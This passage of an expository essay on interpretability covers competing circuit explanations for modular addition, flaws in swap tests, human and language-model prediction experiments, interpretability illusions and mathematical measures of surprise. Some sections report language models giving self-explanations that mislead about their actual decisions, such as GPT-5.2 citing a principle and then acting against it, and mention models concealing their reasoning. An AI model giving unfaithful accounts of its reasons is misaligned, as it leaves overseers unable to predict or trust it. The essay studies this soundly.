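where the Clock's score would be the second factor alone.

Zhong and colleagues could therefore tell the algorithms apart by checking whether the right answer's score depended on the difference between a and b. They compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention they had fixed at a constant, which left it no easy way to multiply, and both models got every pair right.

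| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| How similarly the score responds to small changes in either input (100% = identically) | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| How little the right answer's score depends on the gap between a and b (0 = depends entirely) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy when the embedding keeps only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

After the researchers reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. When they gradually varied the strength of attention, networks switched fairly sharply from one algorithm to the other, and the switch came later in wider networks. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles. Someone who had read Nanda and colleagues and then came across one of these networks would have predicted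 all its answers correctly but been wrong about how it would behave after an intervention.

Later work has questioned whether these are two different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us recover a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In a network, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share. On this account, the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this new prediction for a wide range of moduli, which makes their account more credible.

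In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, analyzing all the neurons with the same frequency as a group. In the supposed Clock network, the inputs to these neurons formed a flat disc, as in the Pizza network, and the neurons responded most strongly when a and b were close. They concluded that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice.

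The disagreement is partly about which part of the network to examine, since Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on the output scores and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues on the first layer of neurons. It is also about what counts as one algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare the situation to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. Much of the original explanation holds either way, including the circles, the few key frequencies and the final scoring step. The middle step, in which the network combines a and b, is in doubt. Experts were still arguing about this explanation almost three years later, even though it was the most thoroughly checked in the field and the network had only one small task.

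### Several explanations for one network

Different networks may well have different mechanisms. It is more troubling if one network has several explanations that all pass the tests.

Maxime Méloux and colleagues looked for such cases in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained tiny networks on logical functions such as exclusive or and listed every candidate explanation. Many circuits within one network reproduced its behaviour perfectly. A single circuit often had several valid interpretations, and several algorithms passed the swap test on the same network. Researchers who study a large model can't make such a list, so when they find one explanation that fits, they don't know how many others also fit.

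Part of the problem is step 2 of the swap test, which assigns variables to activations. Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers usually convert a layer's activations to new coordinates, swap one of those, and convert back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) call this conversion an alignment map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, they proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then any network matches any algorithm for the task, under fairly weak assumptions. They also trained flexible maps on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name, and the swap test gave a score of 100%.

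One of the assumptions is that different inputs lead to different activations, and the nine-weight network shows why it matters. Another way to compute exclusive or is "at least one input is 1, but not both". Before training, this algorithm can't pass the swap test, because the pairs 0, 0 and 1, 1 produce exactly the same hidden values, so no map can recover whether both inputs are 1. After the single training step, the first neuron's values for these two pairs differ by about 0.0007. The network makes no meaningful use of this difference, but a sufficiently complex map could use it to make the algorithm pass, and we would then credit the network with a computation done by the map.

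Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had already shown that swaps can mislead even when the map is simple. Suppose a network takes a number x and has three hidden neurons. The first copies x but doesn't affect the output. The second is always 0, and the third copies x. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so it always equals x. If we run the network on 1 but replace the average of the first two neurons with their average from a run on 5, keeping the difference between them the same, their values go from 1 and 0 to 3 and 2. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the average of these two neurons carried x to the output. But neither neuron normally contributes to the output, and the swap changed it only by activating the second neuron, which is otherwise always 0.

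The usual reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate and stretch the activations but not rearrange them arbitrarily. Sutter and colleagues accept that this restriction blocks their result. However, the restriction amounts to assuming that networks store information linearly, and there is good evidence that they sometimes don't. It also wouldn't have helped with the dormant neuron, since averaging is a linear operation.

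They also found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as training progressed, which suggests a better safeguard. If a simple map works on a trained network but fails on a random one, the difference must come from something the network learned. Researchers can also supplement swaps with other evidence. Nanda and colleagues read the sines and cosines directly from the weights, where a dormant neuron would have been visible. Others turn an explanation into a proof of a network's accuracy and measure how short the proof is, which penalises an explanation that relies on a complicated map.

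Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that generalises well has a single true explanation, its "ur-explanation". They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science that the success of our theories would be a miracle if they weren't roughly true. In their version, it would be a miracle if an explanation correctly predicted the activations at every layer but had nothing to do with what the network does. This is a good reason to think such an explanation is approximately right, but a weaker reason to think it is the only one, because several explanations could be approximately right at different levels of detail, as the Clock, the Pizza and the remainder theorem may be.

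Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that we may not need a unique explanation if the ones we have let us predict and control the network. This seems fine for modular addition with numbers below 59, because there are only 3,481 pairs and anyone can check them all. But a language model will receive inputs that nobody has checked, and two explanations that match on every test so far may give different predictions for those inputs. Someone who has only one of the explanations won't know that the predictions differ.

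### The microprocessor

In all these cases, researchers had no known correct explanation to check theirs against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip with about 3,500 transistors that ran early home computers and game consoles. Engineers designed the chip, so its workings are fully known and explanations of it can be checked. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours", and could record every transistor at every moment.

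They removed transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Many removals had no effect and many stopped every game, but some stopped only one. The transistors in this last group perform small general operations, such as part of adding two numbers, that one game needs and the others don't, so it would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". Some transistors also switched in step with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though their function was unrelated to brightness.

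The methods did recover some real structure. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to a few underlying patterns, some of them matched the clock signal that synchronizes the chip's operations and the signal that determines whether it reads from or writes to memory. But the methods did not reveal that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, or that it has separate units for storing numbers and doing arithmetic, which is what an engineering student would learn first.

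The warning about removals applies directly to neural networks. Ablation can show that a network needs a component for some behaviour, and it is just as tempting to name the component after that behaviour. A component's activity can also predict a network's behaviour without causing it.

The study is less discouraging for interpretability researchers because their task is different. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled program and its architecture to the machine that runs it. On this analogy, Jonas and Kording studied the machine, while the rules of Donkey Kong were in the program. Interpretability researchers already understand the machine and are trying to read the program.

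Geiger and colleagues are optimistic because researchers can measure and change any part of a network with perfect precision, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. Jonas and Kording had the same access to their chip, but it wasn't enough for them to understand how the chip worked. The swap test would have helped them because it requires a claim about what a part represents. If a transistor holds the digit to carry in an addition, then copying its value from another sum should change the result by a predictable amount. A "Donkey Kong" transistor would fail any such test. But the experimenter has to think of carrying digits first. Nanda and colleagues could recognise sines and cosines because mathematicians had already worked out the relevant identities. For most of what a language model does, researchers have no known algorithm to look for.

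## Testing understanding: prediction against the feeling of understanding

Researchers may accept an explanation because it looks sensible when they have no known algorithm to compare it with. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that much of the field relied on the notion that "you'll know it when you see it". They didn't think this was unreasonable, since people are the right judges of what people find clear. But we can't use this standard to choose between two explanations that both seem clear, or to notice that a clear explanation is wrong. A stricter test is to give someone the explanation and see whether they get better at predicting what the model will do.

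### From following a model to predicting it

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) uses "simulatability" for a property of the model itself. In the strictest sense, a model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The nine-weight network meets this standard, and no large language model comes close. Lipton pointed out that size matters more here than the type of model, so a very deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

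Later researchers loosened the definition, calling a model simulatable to the degree that an observer can predict its outputs, usually with the help of an explanation and without doing the arithmetic. Simulatability therefore depends on the explanation and the observer as well as the model. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) notes that a network's raw weights are a perfectly faithful explanation of it but hardly help a person predict anything.

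Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished three levels at which researchers can evaluate explanations:

- **Application-grounded:** experts do their real work with the explanations, as when doctors make diagnoses, and researchers measure whether they do it better. Explanations from human colleagues are an important baseline.
- **Human-grounded:** ordinary people do a simplified task, which is cheaper and easier to control.
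- **Functionally-grounded:** nobody takes part, and researchers measure a stand-in such as the depth of a decision tree. This makes sense only if someone has already shown that people can use explanations of that kind.

Most prediction tests are human-grounded. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim first described it, the person also sees the output and says what would have to change to get a different one. Most later experimenters change the input themselves and ask the person to predict the new output, which is easier to run at scale.

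*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares predictions of a model's answers with and without an explanation. A predictor P first receives a question x, the model's answer y and a changed question x′, and predicts the model's new answer, P(x, y, x′). It then predicts again with an explanation e, P(x, y, e, x′). Only the improvement counts in the explanation's favour, because many models are fairly easy to predict without one.

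### Experiments with people

A careless test can make a useless explanation look helpful. LIME, which fits a simple formula around one input, also shows the network's predicted probability, so anyone who sees a LIME explanation of the test input can read the network's answer from it. People can also ignore the explanation and give the answer they think is correct, which will usually match the output of an accurate network. If they are allowed to skip hard cases, an explanation that applies to very few inputs will look precise.

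Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their experiment to avoid these problems. In the forward test, they gave people explanations for one set of inputs and tested them on another. In the counterfactual test, they explained the network's output for an input and asked people to predict its output for an altered version. They included equal numbers of correct and incorrect network outputs, required people to answer every item, and compared each person's accuracy on the same items before and after the explanations.

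Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and who made 2,166 predictions in total about two networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to classify people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Hase and Bansal compared LIME with four other methods. Anchor lists conditions, such as the presence of a word, under which the network will very probably give the same output. The prototype method shows a similar known example. The decision boundary method shows a series of small edits that changes the output, and the composite method combines the other four. The first two columns of the table separate predictions about film reviews from those about income, and the last two split the same predictions by type of test.

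| | Film reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| Change with LIME (points) | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes are statistically significant, the 11.3 points for LIME on income and the 9.5 points for prototypes in counterfactual tests. Even these may not both be real effects, because with twenty comparisons we would expect about one to pass the usual threshold by chance. But most of the estimates are uncertain by about ten points in either direction, so we can't rule out moderate benefits from the other methods.

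An explanation can be accurate and still not help someone predict a model's answer. In one failure, the network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for this rating. The altered review began "A teary film", so the condition no longer applied and the explanation gave no basis for predicting the new rating, which was negative.

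Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Composite explanations were among the highest rated, although they didn't clearly improve predictions. The ratings also didn't predict who would get an item right. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Hempel's worry that an explanation can be satisfying but poor seems to apply to software too.

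In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people do better with a model they can see in full. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the model's formula. The formula used either two facts about an apartment or eight. The two-fact formula started with a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

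In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the short formula guessed best, while those who saw the long one did worse even than people who saw no formula. So showing people how a model works helps them predict it only if they can take in what they see.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model greatly overpriced it because the formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, no matter how many bedrooms there are. Participants who had seen a formula, short or long, stayed closer to this inflated price than those who hadn't. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

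The other two experiments suggest that seeing a model's formula makes people worse at catching its mistakes only under some conditions. In the third, participants estimated every price before they knew about the model, and those who then saw its formula were no worse than the others at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, those who saw the formula did worse again, but the difference essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself.

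They also noticed that participants without a formula guessed too low when predicting the model's price for the odd apartment, apparently because they assumed the model would account for the layout. These participants understood the model less well, and its price should have surprised them more. But predicting a model's output is a different skill from judging whether it is right, and their mistaken expectation may have helped them estimate the apartment's value more sensibly.

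The formula did help the researchers foresee that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, which is why they picked the unusual apartments. They were looking for a way to make the model fail, while the participants were trying to price apartments.

### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can explain its answers in words, but those explanations may not help anyone predict its other answers. Chen and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, because a BLT contains bacon and people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, it answered "no". Its explanation was reasonable about Morocco but would mislead a reader trying to predict how GPT-4 answers related questions.

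"Do Models Explain Themselves?" measured the "precision" of explanations, which is the share of new questions on which the answer readers infer from the explanation matches the model's actual answer. It excluded questions for which the explanation implied no answer. On yes-or-no factual questions, precision was between 77% and 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Explanations the models wrote before answering were no more precise overall than those written afterwards, although we might expect reasoning that comes first to be closer to the real cause of the answer.

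Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (0.01 to 0.02, depending on the measure). Noise in the ratings can't explain this, since different people's ratings correlated at nearly 0.4. So training a model to write explanations that people like may not make the model easier to predict. The test can detect bad explanations, since precision fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made a model justify an answer it had not chosen.

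But Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well readers would have predicted without an explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added this baseline and reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions described a real record from a dataset and asked for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. The two records in a pair differed in at most two details. Five other language models predicted the tested model's answer to the second question, with and without its explanation of its first answer.

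Their measure, normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made predictions less accurate. All 18 models had positive gains, from 11% to 36.5%, which corresponds to 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy.

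To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
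| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

The models' own explanations were better than the substitutes in every family, even when the substitutes came from stronger models. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The differences are statistically reliable, but the substitutes still provided roughly 90% of the gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from reasons another capable model could also have given. These may still be the real reasons, since different models may decide in similar ways, but the experiment can attribute only a small part of the gain to self-knowledge.

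The average also obscures some bad failures, since about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although someone who believed its explanation would have confidently predicted that it would continue.

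Gains ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes diagnoses. Some of the shortfall comes from inconsistency in the models' answers rather than from the explanations, because a model that sometimes answers the same question differently can't be predicted perfectly. For one of the Qwen models, always guessing its most likely answer would have produced a gain of only 78%, compared with the actual 36%, so inconsistency leaves most of the shortfall unexplained.

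The result also covers only choices between two answers, in situations where the models had no obvious reason to hide anything. Mayne and colleagues say we don't yet know how faithfulness in such cases relates to faithfulness when a model may be trying to conceal its reasoning. Their predictors were also language models, not people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used human participants as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

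Researchers have also begun to use the prediction test as a training goal. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), some instructions state that a simulator will read the model's reasoning and try to predict its answer to an altered question. A model could make its answers easier to predict, and so less surprising, by describing its reasons more fully or by deciding in ways that are easier to describe. Only the first makes its explanations more faithful to how it already behaves.

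### When understanding is an illusion

People often overestimate how well they understand things. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this tendency, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

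One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. As *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out, someone trying to connect a phone to a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" doesn't want to hear about radio waves. Likewise, people who use a chatbot every day may feel that they understand it because they know how to get good answers from it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also feel they know things they could easily look up or ask an AI about. Scientists may overestimate their understanding too, according to *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009).

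A prediction test would quickly expose this illusion. We could ask people what a toilet will do if its float gets stuck, instead of asking how well they understand toilets. Rozenblit and Keil's question about the mechanism served much the same purpose. Researchers can test their own understanding by writing down their predictions before they see the data. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) recommends this practice, called preregistration, for that purpose. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues preregistered their prediction that people would follow a simple, visible model more closely than a complex, hidden one, but they found no such difference in three experiments.

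Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer, can create a similar illusion. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several methods of making these maps. They destroyed what a network had learned by replacing its weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and made a new map at each stage. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change substantially in both tests.

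Maps based on plain gradients, which measure how much each pixel affects the output, changed when the network's weights were randomized, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in an image without using a trained network. People had found the maps convincing because they outlined the bird, which is what a viewer would expect the network to use.

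Here a prediction test would work only with the right controls. Someone who saw the same map for a trained network and a random one would have to make the same predictions about both, and be wrong about at least one. But if the test used only the trained network, the viewer would see the outline of a bird, guess "bird", and usually be right. Hase and Bansal's equal mix of correct and incorrect outputs would prevent this, as would a comparison with people who saw no map.

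*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found a weakness in the sanity checks, whose results depend on the images used. With images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and passed. The method can therefore be useful for some tasks, but where its maps stay the same whatever the weights are, viewers learn about the image rather than the network.

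The apparent meaning of a single neuron can be illusory too. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied an early language model from Google by collecting the sentences that activated a given neuron most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who looked at only one of these collections would have had a clear and confident interpretation of the neuron.

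This was typical. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text. The researchers judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top sentences or a random selection. They agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons but in only 14% of the sets of randomly selected sentences. They also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons with no special role in the network. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each collection occupies its own region of the space of activations, so the sentences furthest out in almost any direction are likely to resemble each other.

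A prediction test might well have missed the mistake about neuron 221 if the new sentences had also come from Quora. A test on Wikipedia sentences would have exposed it, because nobody who believed the song interpretation would have predicted a sentence about the Battle of Britain near the top of the list.

### Do prediction tests reward shallow knowledge?

People can learn to predict a model from superficial patterns in its outputs. If a lending model rejects most applicants under 25, someone who notices this can predict many of its decisions without knowing how it makes them. In the extreme case, the oracle described earlier predicts everything without explaining anything. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that two models may behave identically even though one relies on sound reasoning and the other on fragile shortcuts. For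 example, researchers trained models to classify whether one sentence follows from another, and found that the models could often get the right answer from just one of the two sentences. An observer who assumed that the models compared both sentences would have predicted many of their answers correctly, but for the wrong reason.

A well-designed test partly answers this objection by measuring how much more accurately people predict the model with the explanation than without it. A pattern that anyone can spot from the inputs and outputs alone raises accuracy equally in both cases, so it doesn't affect the difference.

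Testers should also choose inputs on which rival accounts disagree. Two descriptions of the nine-weight network, "yes if exactly one input is 1" and "yes if the inputs differ", both correctly predict all four original cases. For the inputs 5 and 4, the first predicts no and the second predicts yes. The network outputs 0.406, the same as for 1 and 0, which counts as a yes under the earlier cutoff of 0.4. Someone who knows the mechanism could have predicted this, because the hidden neurons respond only to the difference between the inputs.

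Lee and colleagues describe a similar case in a model that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "the doctor". If every doctor in the data is male and every male is a doctor, a neuron that triggers the masculine form could represent either "doctor" or "male". Both interpretations predict its activation equally well until someone tries a sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse. Predictions can also concern interventions, as in the swap test from the previous section, where knowing the regularities in a network's ordinary outputs helps little.

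This seems to me a good answer in principle, but it is hard to put into practice. Mayne and colleagues used small, realistic changes to real records because artificial edits can produce records that make no medical sense. Distant changes can also require information that the explanation doesn't give. If a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and the next question compares a pea with a dollar bill, the predictor has to know how heavy a dollar bill is according to the model. But surface regularities are most likely to hold for small, realistic changes, so the positive result for self-explanations is better evidence about familiar kinds of question than about unfamiliar ones.

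Most of these tests also score each prediction only as right or wrong. A predictor who was 51% sure of a wrong prediction loses the same point as one who was 99% sure, although the model's answer should surprise the more confident predictor much more.

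## What surprise is and how it is measured

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and does only what people know how to tell it to do. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) discusses a variant of this objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing answered that machines surprised him very often, mostly because he hurriedly worked out what to expect. He might assume that the voltage was the same at two points, then forget the assumption by the time he ran the experiment.

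Turing thought the objection that machines can't surprise us rested on a fallacy, the idea that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. The makers of a neural network know all its weights but have worked out very few of the consequences. Turing described being surprised by experiments because he had assumed, without checking, that two voltages were equal. If he had checked them first, the same experiments would not have surprised him. Surprise therefore depends on the observer's expectations as well as on the machine, so we can't say how surprising a model is without saying who is observing it.

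Turing described a small program on the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-digit number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict what it would return for an untried number. But someone with the program and enough time could have worked out every output.

In *Taking Turing by surprise?*, Delacroix (2018) objects that Turing's answer relies on an ambiguity in the word "surprise". An event can surprise us simply because we didn't anticipate it, or because it makes us reconsider how we understand the world. The voltages surprised Turing in the first way, while Lovelace's objection seems to concern the second. The two standard mathematical measures of surprise differ in roughly the same way.

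### Unlikely events and changed beliefs

Surprisal measures how unlikely an event seemed beforehand. If an observer gave an event the probability q, its surprisal in bits is −log₂ q. An event with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/4 has 2 bits, and a certain event has none. Surprisal distinguishes the two predictors from the end of the previous section. On a yes-or-no question, a predictor who was 51% sure of the wrong answer gave the right answer a probability of 49%, so the right answer has a surprisal of 1.03 bits. A predictor who was 99% sure of the wrong answer gave the right one only 1%, so its surprisal is 6.64 bits.

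But unlikely events often don't surprise anyone. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner, 2016) gives the example of parking next to a green BMW with a 5 in its number plate. This was very improbable, but it violated no expectation of the driver's. Similarly, if we consider all sixteen-figure replies equally likely, every reply from Turing's program has a surprisal of about 53 bits, but none would astonish us.

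Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, measure instead how far an observation shifts the observer's beliefs. The observer starts with a probability P(M) for each hypothesis M, sees the data D, and updates to P(M|D). Bayesian surprise is

S = Σ P(M|D) · log₂ [P(M|D) / P(M)],

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. Suppose we think that a chatbot refuses a certain kind of request either 90% of the time or 5% of the time, and consider the two equally likely. A single refusal raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 94.7%. The Bayesian surprise is 0.70 bits, and the surprisal is 1.07 bits. If the data are equally improbable on every hypothesis, as with the BMW, surprisal is high but Bayesian surprise is zero.

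Itti and Baldi tested their measure by tracking the eye movements of eight people watching video clips. Of 10,192 movements, 72% ended at places that were more surprising than average according to their model. When all four viewers of a clip looked at the same place, the figure was 84%. The measure predicted gaze nearly 20% better than the next best one, which was based on outliers. The two measures differ on a shower of randomly coloured dots, for example, which keeps producing outliers long after it has stopped being surprising. However, the model was based only on low-level features such as colour and motion, not on what viewers believed about the scenes, so the experiment provides little evidence about surprise at a chatbot's answers.

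Bayesian surprise also has problems. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that it registers information that only confirms an expectation. If we were already 90% sure that the chatbot usually refuses, another refusal would still have a Bayesian surprise of 0.12 bits. *Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds that an observer with a lot of past data hardly changes their beliefs after one new observation, however important, so its Bayesian surprise is small. The paper's example is the J particle, whose unusually long life would barely have shifted physicists' general beliefs about how long particles last.

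Faraji and colleagues propose a measure of surprise that depends on the observer's confidence. Suppose two observers both give the second of four candidates a 25% chance of becoming chief executive. One gives the first candidate the remaining 75%, and the other considers all four equally likely. If the second candidate wins, surprisal is 2 bits for both observers, but on the new measure the first observer is more surprised, because they expected the first candidate to win.

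*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) counts 18 definitions of surprise and finds no consensus on which is right. Surprisal is the most practical for testing forecasts of a model's behaviour, because it requires only the forecast and the outcome. Bayesian surprise also requires a list of hypotheses and a probability for each.

### Surprise as difficulty of explaining

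Some psychologists think an event surprises people to the degree that they find it hard to explain. Foster and Keane (2013) give the example of coming home to find that the walls have changed colour, in *Surprise! You've Got Some Explaining to Do*. This would hardly be surprising if we had left decorators in the house. It would be more surprising if our only clue was that our friends had been smirking for weeks, and most surprising if we had no clue at all.

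In the first experiment, 40 students read nine short stories and rated the surprise of each outcome from 1 to 7. In one story, Rebecca goes for a swim and notices afterwards that her skin has turned either red or turquoise. Half the students wrote down the first explanation they could think of before giving a rating, and the others answered two simple questions about the story. A second experiment, with 60 students, used a similar design.

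| Average surprise rating | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar outcomes (red skin) | 3.92 | 4.51 |
| Unfamiliar outcomes (turquoise skin) | 5.73 | 6.21 |
| After explaining the outcome | 4.40 | 5.09 |
| After answering questions about the story | 5.27 | 5.56 |

The difference between familiar and unfamiliar outcomes doesn't favour this account over surprisal, since sunburn is also much more probable than turquoise skin. The effect of explaining is better evidence, because both groups read the same kinds of stories. Even so, thinking of a cause may have made an outcome seem more probable in retrospect. Maguire, Maguire and Keane addressed this more directly in *Making Sense of Surprise* by asking people to rate both surprise and probability. According to Foster and Keane, the probability ratings didn't accurately predict the surprise ratings. Foster and Keane later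 tested their account in eight experiments, reported in *Why some surprises are more surprising than others* (2015).

Participants in the 2013 experiments did not have to give a correct explanation. Someone who invents a wrong reason for a chatbot's odd answer may feel less surprised by it, but will not necessarily predict the next answer any better. Surprisal would show whether their predictions had improved, as long as they state a forecast beforehand.

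### Average surprise

Suppose that a model behaves in a certain way in a fraction p of cases, and that an observer gives this behaviour the probability q every time. The surprisal is −log₂ q when the behaviour occurs and −log₂(1 − q) when it doesn't, so the average is

−p log₂ q − (1 − p) log₂(1 − q).

If the behaviour occurs 90% of the time and the observer assigned it a probability of 5%, the observer's average surprise is 0.9 × 4.322 + 0.1 × 0.074, or about 3.90 bits per case.

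Even an observer who knew the true rate would have some surprisal. To separate this part from the part due to the bad forecast, we can write −log₂ q as −log₂ p + log₂(p/q), and do the same for 1 − q. The average then becomes the sum of two quantities:

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

divergence = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The entropy, here 0.47 bits, depends only on the behaviour. The divergence, here 3.43 bits, measures how far the forecast is from the truth. (Bayesian surprise is also a divergence, between the observer's beliefs before and after an observation.) An observer who learns the true rate removes the divergence but leaves the entropy unchanged.

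Other knowledge can reduce the entropy. Suppose one request in ten contains a question mark, and the model behaves one way on those requests and another way on the rest. Someone who knows this can predict every case, so their average surprisal is zero. If a network always gives the same output for the same input, all the entropy comes from treating different inputs as if they were alike. If a chatbot picks its words partly at random, some entropy remains even for an observer who knows everything about the model and the input.

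### Less surprise without more understanding

An observer can lower their average surprisal without learning anything about the model by spreading their probabilities more evenly. Someone who gives every yes-or-no question 50% never has a surprisal above 1 bit. An observer can also lower it by keeping a record of what the model does. The table compares three forecasts for the same behaviour, and the last column shows the result if the model receives new kinds of request and the rate of that behaviour drops to 10%.

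| Forecast | Surprisal if it occurs | Surprisal if it doesn't | Average at a true rate of 90% | Average at a true rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.32 | 0.07 | 3.90 | 0.50 |
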